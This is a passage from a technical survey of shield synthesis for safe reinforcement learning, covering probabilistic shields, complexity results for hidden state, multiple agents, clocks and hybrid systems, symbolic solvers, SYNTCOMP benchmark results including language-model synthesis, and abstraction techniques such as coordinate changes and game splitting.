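For a positive threshold, the simplest rule allows an action if its risk, assuming the safest choices afterwards, is below the threshold. If no action in a state qualifies, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the actions whose risk is close to the lowest available. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), always compares actions with each other. It allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk in that state, for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk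 of 1%, it allows risks up to 2%. It counts only violations within a limited number of steps, because in the long run the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does.

Rules that apply to each action separately do not limit the total risk. If an action has a 1% risk of failure and the shield allows it 100 times in a row, the agent fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

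*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule can fully repair this. For every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, it gives a five-state MDP in which no shield both respects the threshold and allows every strategy that respects it. For a threshold of 50%, a fair coin first sends the agent to state s₁ or s₂. In each, one action leads to the unsafe state and another to a safe one. An agent that takes the unsafe action in only one of s₁ and s₂ fails half the time, which is acceptable, but an agent that takes it in both always fails. When the play reaches s₁, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in s₂, so it must either block an acceptable agent or let an unacceptable one through.

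So a single most permissive shield exists only for zero risk. Otherwise, someone has to decide where to allow the risk. Heck and colleagues build shields that can't allow anything more without exceeding the risk threshold, and there are usually many of these. One for the coin example allows the fatal action in s₁ but not in s₂, and another does the reverse. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the decision to the agent. Each state comes with a risk budget, and with every action the agent declares a budget for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be lower than the unavoidable risk in its state. In the coin example, the agent can declare 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, but not 1 for both.

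### Chance in succinct models and with deadlines

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) defines a succinct MDP by Boolean variables and a circuit that computes the transition probabilities, so writing out the model and solving it takes exponential time. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a strategy can reach a goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the plan may take only polynomially many steps. Circuit games have the same complexity in both cases.

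When chance sets the environment's inputs, even deciding whether a shield can reduce the risk of error to exactly 0 is EXPTIME-hard, by a reduction from safety games given as circuits. The reduction replaces the environment's choices with coin flips. If the system can win the original game, it can keep the risk at 0. If it can't, the environment can force an error within finitely many rounds, and the coin flips match the environment's moves with positive probability. A model with both chance and an opponent is a stochastic game. The polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026 also solves these games on explicit graphs.

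A deadline can make even an explicit MDP hard to solve. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) shows that deciding whether a given first action maximises the chance of reaching a target within H steps is EXPTIME-complete if H is written in binary. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, and a probability that halves at every step can need exponentially many digits. Without a deadline, the same question takes polynomial time. The result concerns only very long deadlines, because value iteration needs just ten rounds for a horizon of ten.

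### Hidden state

If the system sees only part of the state, a shield may allow an action only if it is safe in every state that the system could be in. The standard solution, which Finkbeiner attributes to John Reif, tracks the set of these states. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, call this set the belief support; we shorten this to belief. After action a and observation z, the belief B becomes

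B′ = { s′ : action a can lead from some s in B to s′, and s′ can produce z }.

Treating each belief as a state gives a new game with no hidden state. A belief is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state, and the attractor algorithm finds the beliefs from which the system can stay safe. The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, because m states have 2^m − 1 nonempty subsets.

Consider a robot on a ledge with positions 1, 2 and 3. In each step it must move one place left or right, and it falls if it moves left from 1 or right from 3. A robot that knows its position can stay safe from all three. Without any sensor, it has seven possible beliefs:

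| Belief | After moving left | After moving right | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | falls | {2} | right |
| {2} | {1} | {3} | either |
| {3} | {2} | falls | left |
| {1, 2} | may fall | {2, 3} | right |
| {2, 3} | {1, 2} | may fall | left |
| {1, 3} | may fall | may fall | nothing, lost |
| {1, 2, 3} | may fall | may fall | nothing, lost |

A robot with belief {1, 2} can survive forever by alternating between right and left, without finding out where it is. Positions 1 and 3 are each safe on their own, but they need opposite moves, so the belief {1, 3} is lost. A lamp that lights up at position 3 would prevent any lost belief from occurring, because it splits {1, 3} into {1} and {3}, and {1, 2, 3} into {1, 2} and {3}.

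Every subset of a winning belief is also winning, because the same moves work. A program can therefore store only the largest winning beliefs, which are {1, 2} and {2, 3} for the robot without a lamp. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) uses this kind of representation, called an antichain, to avoid building the whole belief game. This often saves a lot of computation, but it does not improve the worst-case complexity.

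### Why hidden state is hard even on a small graph

The proof again uses an alternating machine M with s memory cells, where s is polynomial in the length of the input. The system must write out M's configurations, one cell per step, and M's accepting state must never appear. The environment makes M's existential choices openly, and the system makes the universal ones. Before play begins, the environment secretly picks one cell to check. Each state of the graph then has to store only the positions of the chosen cell and the cell being written, and the recent contents of the chosen cell and its neighbours. The graph therefore needs about s² states, times a constant that depends on M.

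If the system writes any cell incorrectly, the environment may have chosen that cell, so the belief contains an unsafe state. The system therefore has to write every cell correctly, and it can stay safe if and only if M does not accept. The graph is small, but a belief holds the whole tape because it contains one possibility for every cell.

Safety games with hidden state are therefore EXPTIME-complete even if the input lists every state and move. The exponential is in the number of states in the original model. Carr and colleagues describe shield synthesis as EXPTIME-complete in the number of "agent and belief states", but the attractor algorithm needs only linear time once all beliefs are listed. A game given by a circuit with n variables can have 2^(2^n) beliefs. Reif (1984) proves in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* that the hardest games of this succinct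 kind are complete for doubly exponential time.

Synthesis is easier when the system has no observations, like the robot without a lamp, because it then just follows a fixed sequence of actions. Finding the sequence is a path problem on beliefs, and a program can follow the path while storing only a few beliefs of m bits each. This takes polynomial memory on an explicit graph and exponential memory for a circuit. Jones (1977), in *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information*, shows that a simple game with one token on a graph needs polynomial space when played blindfold, whereas polynomial time is enough if the players can see. *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, by Chatterjee and Doyen, distinguishes games in which only one player lacks information from games in which both do. This distinction doesn't matter for a shield that tolerates no risk, since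 it has to withstand even an environment that guesses correctly.

Finkbeiner notes that synthesis from LTL specifications remains 2EXPTIME-complete when some inputs are hidden. The algorithm already has to determinize a nondeterministic automaton, and that automaton can also guess the hidden inputs, so the same step handles them.

Hidden state and chance together make synthesis much harder than either does alone. If the designer tolerates some risk, the shield must track the probability of each possible state, not only which states are possible. Even with two states, there are infinitely many such distributions. Whether some strategy keeps the risk below a given positive threshold is undecidable. This result goes back to a 2003 paper on probabilistic planning by Madani, Hanks and Condon, cited in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024).

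### Several agents without communication

A central shield treats a team of agents as one player whose actions are all combinations of the agents' actions. If the agents can't communicate, each needs its own shield. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a rule that requires an even number of agents to choose a certain action. Whether the action is safe for one agent then depends on what the others choose at the same time.

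If all agents see the same observations, the only problem is permissiveness, meaning how much freedom the shield leaves the agents. Melcer and colleagues point out that, for any central shield, one can fix a single safe combination of actions for each situation in advance. Each agent then knows which action to take but has no freedom left. Their algorithm starts from this solution and adds actions for one agent at a time, as long as every resulting combination is safe and the agents can still work out the shield's next state.

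The situation is different if the agents see different things. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that synthesis is then undecidable, even for two agents. To see why, let M be an ordinary Turing machine that starts on an empty tape. From time to time, the environment privately asks agent A or agent B for its next configuration of M, and the agent writes it out, one symbol per step. Neither agent learns when the other receives a request. The requirement has four parts:

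- The first configuration that each agent writes is M's starting configuration.
- If both agents begin at the same moment and have written equally many configurations before, they write the same one.
- If both begin at the same moment and A has written exactly one more before, A writes the successor of B's configuration.
- M's halting state never appears.

A finite automaton can check all this. It only has to track whether A is level with B or one configuration ahead. It compares symbols that arrive at almost the same time and stops checking if the environment lets the agents get further apart.

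Both agents must begin with the starting configuration. Suppose each of them always writes its k-th configuration correctly. When A receives request k + 1, B may be receiving its k-th request at the same moment, so A must write the successor, configuration k + 1. When B receives request k + 1, A may be receiving its own request k + 1, so B must write that configuration too. By induction, both agents reproduce M's entire computation. They can stay safe forever exactly if M never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts.

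If M runs forever, the agents may need unlimited memory to write ever longer configurations. For agents with finite memory, one can instead require that a halting configuration eventually appears if the requests continue. The agents can achieve this exactly when M halts, so the problem is also undecidable for finite-memory agents.

The argument depends on each agent having information that the other cannot deduce. If A could see B's requests, A could write correct configurations only when B's output exposed A to a check. Finkbeiner says an architecture has an information fork when two processes receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other received. Synthesis from temporal logic is decidable for exactly the architectures without an information fork, such as a pipeline in which each process passes data to the next. In these architectures, the agents can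 be ordered by how much they know, and the algorithm eliminates them one by one, starting with the best informed. Its running time outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials as the number of agents increases. Peterson, Reif and Azhar, in *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, give an upper bound of k + 1 repeated exponentials for k players and prove that such a blow-up can occur.

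The two-agent problem remains undecidable when specifications are restricted to safety, because the first version of the requirement on A and B is already a safety requirement. Finkbeiner notes that the problem becomes decidable if the specification consists of one condition on A's inputs and outputs and another on B's, so that it never relates one agent's outputs to the other's. Limiting the length of the play also makes it decidable. According to *Constraint Logic*, team games with hidden information are complete for NEXPTIME, the nondeterministic version of EXPTIME, if every play ends within polynomially many moves. They are in NEXPTIME because an algorithm can guess a table with an action for every possible sequence of observations, then check it against all plays.

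### Clocks

A timed game has finitely many locations and several clocks that all run at the same speed. Moves may depend on the clocks, as in "leave only if x is between 2 and 3", and may reset some of them to zero. In Bertrand and colleagues' version, each player proposes a delay and a move. The move with the shorter delay takes place, or the environment's move if the delays are equal.

The clocks can take infinitely many values, but these can be grouped into regions. Let K be the largest number in the game's rules. Two settings of the clocks are in the same region, and allow the same future moves, if they agree on which clocks exceed K and, for the other clocks, on the whole-number parts, which values are whole numbers, and the order of the fractional parts. If each clock has its own limit in place of K, two clocks with limits 2 and 1 have 28 regions. The attractor algorithm works on regions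 as it does on states, and it terminates because there are finitely many regions. Their number grows exponentially with the number of clocks and with the number of digits in the constants, so timed safety games are in EXPTIME.

Timed games are also EXPTIME-hard, because clocks can store bits. If the rules may compare two clocks, a pair of clocks can represent 1 if they show the same time and 0 if they don't, and the bit doesn't change as time passes. A timed game can therefore store the variables of a succinct safety game in pairs of clocks and evaluate that game's circuit gate by gate.

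Two properties of ordinary safety games can also fail in real time. Bertrand and colleagues describe a game in which each player wants to move first and must choose a delay strictly between 0 and 1. Whatever delay one player commits to, the other can choose a shorter one, so neither has a winning strategy. A shield in a timed game may therefore have to block an action even though the environment has no fixed plan for exploiting it. A player may also make infinitely many moves in a finite time, each quicker than the last. A system could then avoid a danger due in one second by keeping the play from ever reaching that point, so the rules have to exclude such plays.

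### Variables that change at different speeds

In a hybrid game, continuous variables can follow laws other than a clock's. Even constant speeds make the problem undecidable, which can be proved with a few water tanks. A machine with two counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero is as powerful as a Turing machine, and the tanks can simulate it. One tank stores a counter's value n as 2^(−n) litres. To increase the counter, this tank drains at 2 litres a second while an empty second tank fills at 1 litre a second, until the first is empty. The second tank then holds half the original amount, which represents n + 1. Exchanging the two speeds doubles the amount and decreases the counter. The counter is zero exactly when the level is 1 litre.

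If the plant becomes unsafe when the machine halts, no algorithm can decide in general whether the plant is safe. The plant involves no choices, so even checking a finished controller is undecidable. But the construction needs exact levels, and a counter value of 40 corresponds to less than a trillionth of a litre, which no real tank could maintain.

Designers usually avoid the problem by dividing the continuous space into a grid and treating each cell as one state. To guarantee safety, the model must include a move to every cell that the system could reach from any point in the current one. This makes the environment stronger than it really is, so the shield may block safe actions. If the game on the grid has no solution, a finer grid may still have one.

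With c cells in each of d dimensions, a grid has c^d cells. A drone with three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates needs 10^12 cells at 100 per dimension, and a limit of a billion cells allows only 31 per dimension. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, which is 64 for the drone. The grid is in effect a succinct game with d · log₂ c bits of state, so the number of bits grows linearly with the number of dimensions but only logarithmically with the resolution.

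The table below orders the problems roughly by complexity, from the lowest to undecidable. The last column applies when the input describes the states by variables, clocks or equations.

| Safety problem | All states listed | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Full information, no chance | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Grid with c cells in each of d dimensions | linear in the size of the graph on c^d cells | exponential in d |
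| Chance, lowest achievable risk | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Clocks | infinitely many states | EXPTIME-complete |
| Hidden state, no observations | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hidden state, some observations | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Several agents, ordered by how much they know | decidable, up to one more exponential per agent | decidable, up to one more exponential per agent |
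| Two agents with private information | undecidable | undecidable |
| Hidden state and chance, with a positive risk threshold | undecidable | undecidable |
| Variables that change at different speeds | infinitely many states | undecidable |

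## How large are the games that solvers handle?

A program that lists every move would need about ten years to solve the game for ten tanks. A symbolic solver can do it in well under a second because it describes whole sets of states with a diagram or a formula, without listing individual states, and runs the attractor algorithm on these descriptions. The difficulty of a game for a symbolic solver therefore depends less on the number of states than on how compactly the solver can describe the sets it computes and how many rounds it needs.

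### Sets of states as decision diagrams

Many symbolic solvers store sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), in which every path tests the variables in the same order. The table below is a BDD for one tank of capacity 8. Looking up a state means starting at node 1 and following the answers. The "twos bit" is the middle binary digit of the level, which is on at levels 2, 3, 6 and 7.

| Node | Question | If no | If yes |
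|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the valve locked? | winning | node 2 |
| 2 | Is the valve open? | node 3 | node 5 |
| 3 | Is the level at least 4? | node 4 | winning |
| 4 | Is the twos bit on? | lost | winning |
| 5 | Is the level at least 4? | winning | node 6 |
| 6 | Is the twos bit on? | winning | lost |

Ten copies of this diagram, one after the other, form the 60-node diagram for ten tanks.

One round of the attractor algorithm turns the diagram for a set S of lost states into a diagram for a larger set. In a circuit game, where the environment chooses its inputs u before the system responds with c, the solver proceeds as follows:

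1. In the diagram for S, replace each latch by the function that computes its next value. The result depends on the current state, u and c, and is true if the next state lies in S.
2. Remove each of the system's inputs by setting it to 0 and to 1 and joining the two diagrams with "and", since every response must lead into S.
3. Remove each of the environment's inputs in the same way, but with "or", since one bad input is enough.
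4. Add the result to S, and stop if S has not changed.

Joining two diagrams with a and b nodes takes at most about a · b steps, however many states they describe. In step 4, the solver only has to check whether the old and new diagrams are identical, because each set has exactly one fully merged diagram for a fixed order of variables.

In the tank game the system moves first, so steps 2 and 3 are swapped. The first round finds the lost states of all ten tanks, and the second finds nothing new. The diagrams grow linearly with the number of tanks if the variable order keeps each tank's variables together.

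Suppose the order instead puts all ten lock bits first, then all ten valve bits, then the levels. When a path reaches the levels, the diagram must still distinguish, for every tank, whether its valve is free, locked open or locked closed. Each of the 3^10 = 59,049 combinations needs its own node, except the one where every valve is free. The same set of states therefore takes more than 59,000 nodes, compared with 60 before. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools rely on rules of thumb. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, describe one for their synthesis tool and call the dependence on variable order notorious.

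For integer multiplication, no variable order keeps the decision diagram small. In 2001 Philipp Woelfel strengthened Bryant's lower bound, which implies that the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two 128-bit numbers has more than 3 × 10^17 nodes. For ten-bit numbers, the bound is too low to rule out a diagram of practical size, so a shield whose model multiplies a speed by a short time may still be feasible.

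A BDD solver can also take too long on a game whose diagrams all stay small. Suppose a 60-bit counter counts down to an error that the system cannot prevent. The system loses from every state, but each round of solving adds only one more counter value to the set of states known to be losing. No diagram for these sets needs more than 60 nodes, yet the solver needs about 2^60 rounds, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million rounds per second.

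Diagrams can also describe the moves while the states remain in a list. Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues do this for LTL over finite traces in *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs*. With i inputs and o outputs, every state has 2^(i+o) combinations to consider, a problem they call alphabet explosion. They give each state a diagram that tests the inputs and then the outputs. Its leaves are the possible next states. This diagram is already a game, because the environment chooses the branch at an input node and the system chooses it at an output node. In their example, eight nodes replace the 64 combinations of four states and four variables. Their tool builds the diagrams one state at a time and solves the game as it goes.

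### Learning the winning region clause by clause

Formulas made of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, are sometimes much smaller than BDDs. Stating that two n-bit numbers are equal takes 2n clauses, two for each pair of bits, regardless of variable order. In other cases the BDD is much smaller. Stating that an even number of 20 switches are on takes 524,288 clauses, whereas a BDD needs 39 nodes.

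Solvers for satisfiability (SAT) and for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) work on clauses. Bloem and colleagues used both kinds in a tool called Demiurge. It starts with a formula F that describes all states that are not yet unsafe, and strengthens F until it describes the winning region:

1. Look for a state in F and an environment input for which every system response leads out of F.
2. If there is none, F describes the winning region, so stop.
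3. Otherwise the state is lost. Drop conditions from its description, one at a time, as long as every state that still fits is lost too. Add a clause to F that excludes them all, and return to step 1.

Suppose the solver finds that a tank is lost when its valve is locked open at level 7, which is 111 in binary. Dropping the last digit adds level 6, which is also lost. Dropping either of the other digits would add a winning state, at level 3 or level 5, so the solver keeps them. The new clause requires the valve to be free or closed, or the level to be below 6. A second clause covers a valve locked closed at level 1. With two clauses per tank, twenty clauses describe the 25^10 winning states of ten tanks.

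The search in step 1 has the form "there is … such that for every …". A QBF solver can handle this directly, but a SAT solver handles only "there is", so the SAT version uses two solvers. The first finds a candidate state and input, and the second searches for a response that stays in F. If a response exists, the first solver excludes that pair, along with others for which the same response works. If none exists, the state is lost.

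Bloem and colleagues found the version with two SAT solvers significantly faster than the one with a QBF solver. Partly expanding the quantifiers and ignoring states that no play can reach each gave a further speed-up of more than tenfold. On the benchmarks of the annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, a parallel version of Demiurge ran about ten times as fast as a simple BDD tool and produced circuits about a hundred times smaller. It was only competitive with AbsSynthe, a highly optimised BDD tool. All other entries in the 2014 and 2015 competitions used BDDs. Demiurge did particularly well on some classes of benchmarks, and Bloem and colleagues recommend it as a complement to BDDs, which fits the examples of equal numbers and even counts.

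### Storing only the boundary

Antichains represent winning beliefs in games with hidden state, and they also work in games where more of a quantity is always better for the system. If a robot can stay safe with its battery at 30%, it can also stay safe at 40%, so a solver needs to store only the lowest sufficient charge for each position. With several such quantities, the antichain may contain many points, none better than another in every quantity.

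The safety games that Filiot and colleagues build from LTL formulas have a similar property, because the system does better with lower counts of marked visits. With two counters and a limit of K = 3, there are 25 positions, since each counter can be inactive (the lowest value), 0, 1, 2 or 3. If the system wins from all positions up to (1, 3) and all positions up to (3, 1), these two positions are enough to represent 21 winning positions.

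An antichain needs no variable order, but it can contain exponentially many points. It also doesn't help with a tank's water level, which is dangerous when either too high or too low.

Zhu and colleagues compared their BDD method for Safety LTL with Acacia+, which uses antichains, and Unbeast, which uses BDDs. Their method converts the negated formula into first-order logic over finite sequences, builds an automaton that recognises violations, and solves the resulting game with BDDs. It performed best overall. However, Acacia+ and Unbeast accept all of LTL, so part of the advantage probably comes from specialising in safety rather than from using BDDs.

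### From one bus arbiter to 1,586 benchmarks

The first industrial designs synthesised automatically from their specifications date from 2007. One was an arbiter for the AMBA bus, ARM's standard for connecting the parts of a chip. Up to 16 components share the bus, and the arbiter decides which of them may use it. Each component has a request, a lock and a grant signal. With 16 components, these signals alone give 48 Boolean variables, with 2.8 × 10^14 combinations. A team that included Roderick Bloem and Amir Pnueli avoided the determinisation step of general LTL synthesis by writing the requirements in GR(1), the LTL fragment whose games have only three priorities. They solved the game with BDDs. The resulting circuits worked but were far larger than an arbiter designed by hand.

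SYNTCOMP, a competition for reactive synthesis tools, has run every year since 2014. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for 2018 to 2021. The competition has separate tracks for safety games given by circuits, for LTL formulas and for parity games. Each tool has an hour per benchmark, a model checker verifies the controllers, and the rules allow no wrong answers.

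The parity track shows how hard determinisation is. When the organisers set it up in 2020, they tried to translate the LTL benchmarks into deterministic parity automata with a standard tool. Few translations succeeded, and the 121 resulting automata were all small.

The 2025 competition had 1,586 LTL benchmarks. A tool called ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 of them, two more than SemML, which uses machine learning. Křetínský and colleagues, who develop SemML, attribute their second place to an easily fixed crash on new benchmarks. They then tested a new version and three other tools on 1,585 benchmarks from the same competition, with 30 minutes per benchmark:

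| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Solved as a state machine | Solved as a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 (2026) | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

All four tools solved 924 of these benchmarks within ten seconds, and no tool solved any of another 128 within the limit, so the comparison depends on the remaining 533. On benchmarks where at least one tool took more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 built circuits on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt.

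### Where machine learning comes in

SemML translates the formula into a parity game but is designed to avoid building the whole game. Each state is labelled with formulas that describe what the rest of the play must satisfy. A learned model uses these labels to predict which moves are likely to win, and SemML explores those first. It periodically checks whether either the system or the environment can win without leaving the explored part. If so, SemML does not need to build the rest.

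The predictions affect only the order of exploration, so a bad prediction wastes time but cannot produce a wrong controller. Křetínský and colleagues trained the models only on artificial formulas, not on the competition's benchmarks. The first version, described in *SemML* (2025), was the first tool using machine learning to beat the best conventional tools at LTL synthesis.

Language models instead write the controller directly. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested this approach in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229 of the competition's benchmarks. They had to guard against machines that get stuck, because an LTL formula constrains only infinite runs, and a stuck machine has none and so satisfies every formula.

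*Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models and a different set-up. A language model reads the specification and writes a program in Verilog, a hardware design language. If it judges the specification unrealizable, it writes a strategy for the environment instead. A model checker then has ten minutes to prove the program correct or find a run that violates the specification, which the language model can use to repair the program. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 benchmarks at the first attempt and 1,467 after two repairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at the first attempt and 1,355 after two repairs. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

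Schmitt and colleagues stress that GPT-5.5 solved 170 more benchmarks than the winner of the 2025 competition. Its lead over SemML 2.0, which came out a month before their paper, is only 55, even counting every benchmark where SemML 2.0 only decided whether a controller exists. The comparison is also loose because the symbolic tools ran under a time limit on fixed hardware, whereas the language models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 benchmarks.

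Results from the LTL track overstate how well solvers would handle shield synthesis. The competition requires one controller, and SemML stops exploring once it has found one. Building a maximally permissive shield requires finding every winning state that the agent might reach, including states that SemML's controller would never visit. A language model that writes one correct controller does not identify all of these states either.

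### What separates solved from unsolved

In these reports, the number of components most clearly separates the benchmarks that tools solve from those they don't. Many benchmarks come in families, such as an arbiter for two clients, three clients and so on. Schmitt and colleagues took 57 families and set each to the largest size in the competition. The best symbolic tools solved 19 of the 57, or a third, though they solved 82% of the whole collection. Gemini solved about 38 of the 57 and GPT-5.5 about 41.

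One family shows why size affects the methods differently. A detector watches n clients, up to 27 in the largest version, and may signal only when every client has reported since the last signal. A controller has to remember which clients have reported. Because different sets of clients require different behaviour later, any state machine for the largest version needs at least 2^27 − 1 = 134,217,727 states. The Verilog program that Schmitt and colleagues print has 18 lines and keeps the set in a 27-bit register. SemML builds a state machine before it produces a circuit, so the state machine can be very large even when the final circuit is small.

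Writing programs shifts the difficulty to verifying them, and Schmitt and colleagues name model checking as a bottleneck. They also asked the models for programs that work for any number of clients, a problem that is undecidable in general. The models produced such a program for 35 to 38 of the 57 families, but the model checker could test each one only up to the largest size in the competition, which does not prove it correct for larger sizes.

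A designer cannot use these percentages to estimate how likely a tool is to solve a new specification. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the organisers generate larger members of a family whenever more than one tool easily solves all the existing ones. The collection will therefore always contain unsolved benchmarks, and the share solved depends on how far the organisers scale each family. Researchers also contributed many of the benchmarks from their own work. Industry had not adopted synthesis when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, so there was little industrial use to draw a more representative sample from.

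### Why this does not contradict the lower bounds

Tools solve most of these benchmarks in seconds. This is consistent with a worst-case bound, because the 1,586 formulas need not include any of the hard ones. The benchmarks also have structure that the Turing machine formulas in the lower-bound proof can lack. For example, an arbiter treats its clients alike, so much of its specification repeats one pattern. Each requirement usually relates only a few signals, which keeps diagrams small and clauses short.

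A BDD solver's running time is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit, the number of rounds and the size of the largest diagram. Deciding circuit games is EXPTIME-complete, so no solver can do it in polynomial time. Therefore, for any polynomial in the size of the circuit, infinitely many circuits exceed it in the number of rounds or the size of the largest diagram. A better variable order cannot prevent this unless finding the order takes more than polynomial time.

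The bounds also apply to machine learning. A language model combined with a model checker is a deterministic program once its random seed is fixed, so if it always stops within singly exponential time, it must fail on infinitely many LTL formulas. It can still be the better tool when a specification has a short controller that state-based methods cannot find in time, as with the set-remembering formula.

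## How do shield designers reach larger systems, and what do they give up?

Shield designers can make a game smaller before solving it by leaving out variables, choosing a better grid, splitting it into several small games, or postponing part of the work until the system runs.

Designers can simplify the game in two ways without invalidating the safety proof. They can give the environment extra moves, because a shield that is safe against a stronger environment is also safe against the real one. They can also remove moves from the system, as long as every state in the shield's region keeps at least one move that stays within the region. Either change can shrink the winning region, so the shield may block more safe actions, or the solver may find no shield even though one exists. Removing moves from the environment is dangerous, because the solver may then accept a shield that fails against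 the real environment.

### Leaving out variables

A shield needs a variable only if that variable appears in the safety requirement or influences, directly or indirectly, one that does. Designers can drop all other variables without giving anything up. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this can make a shield computable even where the same methods could not compute the best policy.

One example is the cart-pole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) define safety as keeping the angle small. The pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the push, but not on the cart's position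 or velocity, so they leave those two variables out of the shield. A grid with 30 divisions per variable then has 900 cells instead of 810,000. The agent still learns to keep the cart near its starting point because it is rewarded for doing so, but the shield does not enforce this.

If a dropped variable does affect safety, the model has to allow every behavior that the variable could cause. For example, if the inflow into a tank depends on the pressure in the water main, a model without the pressure must let the environment choose any inflow between the lowest and highest possible. The shield becomes more cautious but remains correct. A model that assumed typical pressure would exclude some inflows that can occur, and the proof would no longer apply to the real tank.

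### Changing the coordinates before laying a grid

When a grid divides continuous variables into cells, the algorithm has to treat a move that is possible from one point in a cell as possible from everywhere in the cell. These moves can add up until no safe cell is left.

Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a point that circles a round obstacle centred on the origin. Every starting position outside the obstacle is safe, because the point's distance from the centre never changes. But on a grid of 16 squares, the attractor algorithm marks every square as lost. In polar coordinates (angle and radius), the cell borders follow the circles, so no safe cell leads to an unsafe one.

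The algorithm finds where a cell in the new coordinates can lead by converting it to the original coordinates, applying the laws of motion and converting the result back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is safe whatever coordinates the designer chooses, but a poor choice may yield no shield. Their second system is a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion by hitting it occasionally. A grid over energy and velocity works well because energy stays constant while the ball is in the air. A grid over energy and height fails because these two numbers don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling, so the algorithm marks every cell as lost.

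| System | Cells, original grid | Cells, new coordinates | Time, original grid | Time, new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The new shields did not reduce the agents' performance. In the satellite task, the agent earned an average reward of 1.50 with the new shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original grid and 1.12 without a shield. The original grid had marked a large safe area around the central obstacle as lost.

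However, someone has to find suitable coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues used physics to find them for the satellite and the ball. For the cart-pole, they ran the algorithm for only three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve to the resulting rough boundary, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve.

The short times also depend on finding each cell's successors by simulating sample points. The proof does not cover this shortcut, which can miss some of the environment's moves. On the original grid for the ball, a method guaranteed to find all successors took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for sampling.

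### Two tanks and one pump

Splitting a game helps most when the system has several similar parts. For independent tanks, separate shields allow exactly the actions a joint shield would.

Separate shields can conflict if two tanks with capacity 8 share a pump and only one valve may be open at a time. Each tank's shield forces its valve open at level 1, so if both tanks are at level 1, the shields require both valves to be open in the same step.

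One repair is to solve the joint game. It has 28² = 784 combinations of individually safe tank states, but 196 of them are unsafe because both valves are open. When both valves are closed and free, there are 49 combinations of levels, and the system loses only from the four where neither tank is above level 2. Whichever valve opens has to stay open for two steps, and in that time the other tank can drain from 2 to 0. A tank at level 3 would still be at level 1 after two steps, when the pump can switch to it.

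The joint shield therefore has to act earlier than the separate ones. If both tanks are at level 3, the separate shields let both valves stay closed, but after one more step both levels may be 2. The joint shield makes one of the valves open immediately, and it doesn't matter which.

This choice also makes the joint shield hard to split. When both tanks are at level 3, it is safe to open either valve, but not both or neither. If each tank's own shield allowed both opening and waiting, both valves could open or both could stay shut. Melcer and colleagues call a joint shield Cartesian if, in every situation, letting each agent choose freely from its own list of actions produces exactly the safe combinations. A Cartesian shield can be split without loss, provided that each agent can also work out the shield's next state by itself. Otherwise, one agent gets priority. For instance, the first tank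 might always take the pump when both are at level 3, which rules out the safe option of opening the second valve instead.

Melcer and colleagues measured this loss for two robots that must not collide. Each robot has five moves, so there are 25 combinations. The joint shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and 22.07 remained after the split. The shield tracks only the robots' relative position, so the same one works on four different maps. The shielded robots never collided in any test, whereas unshielded robots collided about 12 times in 100 episodes on one map. The split lowered the average reward on some maps and raised it on others.

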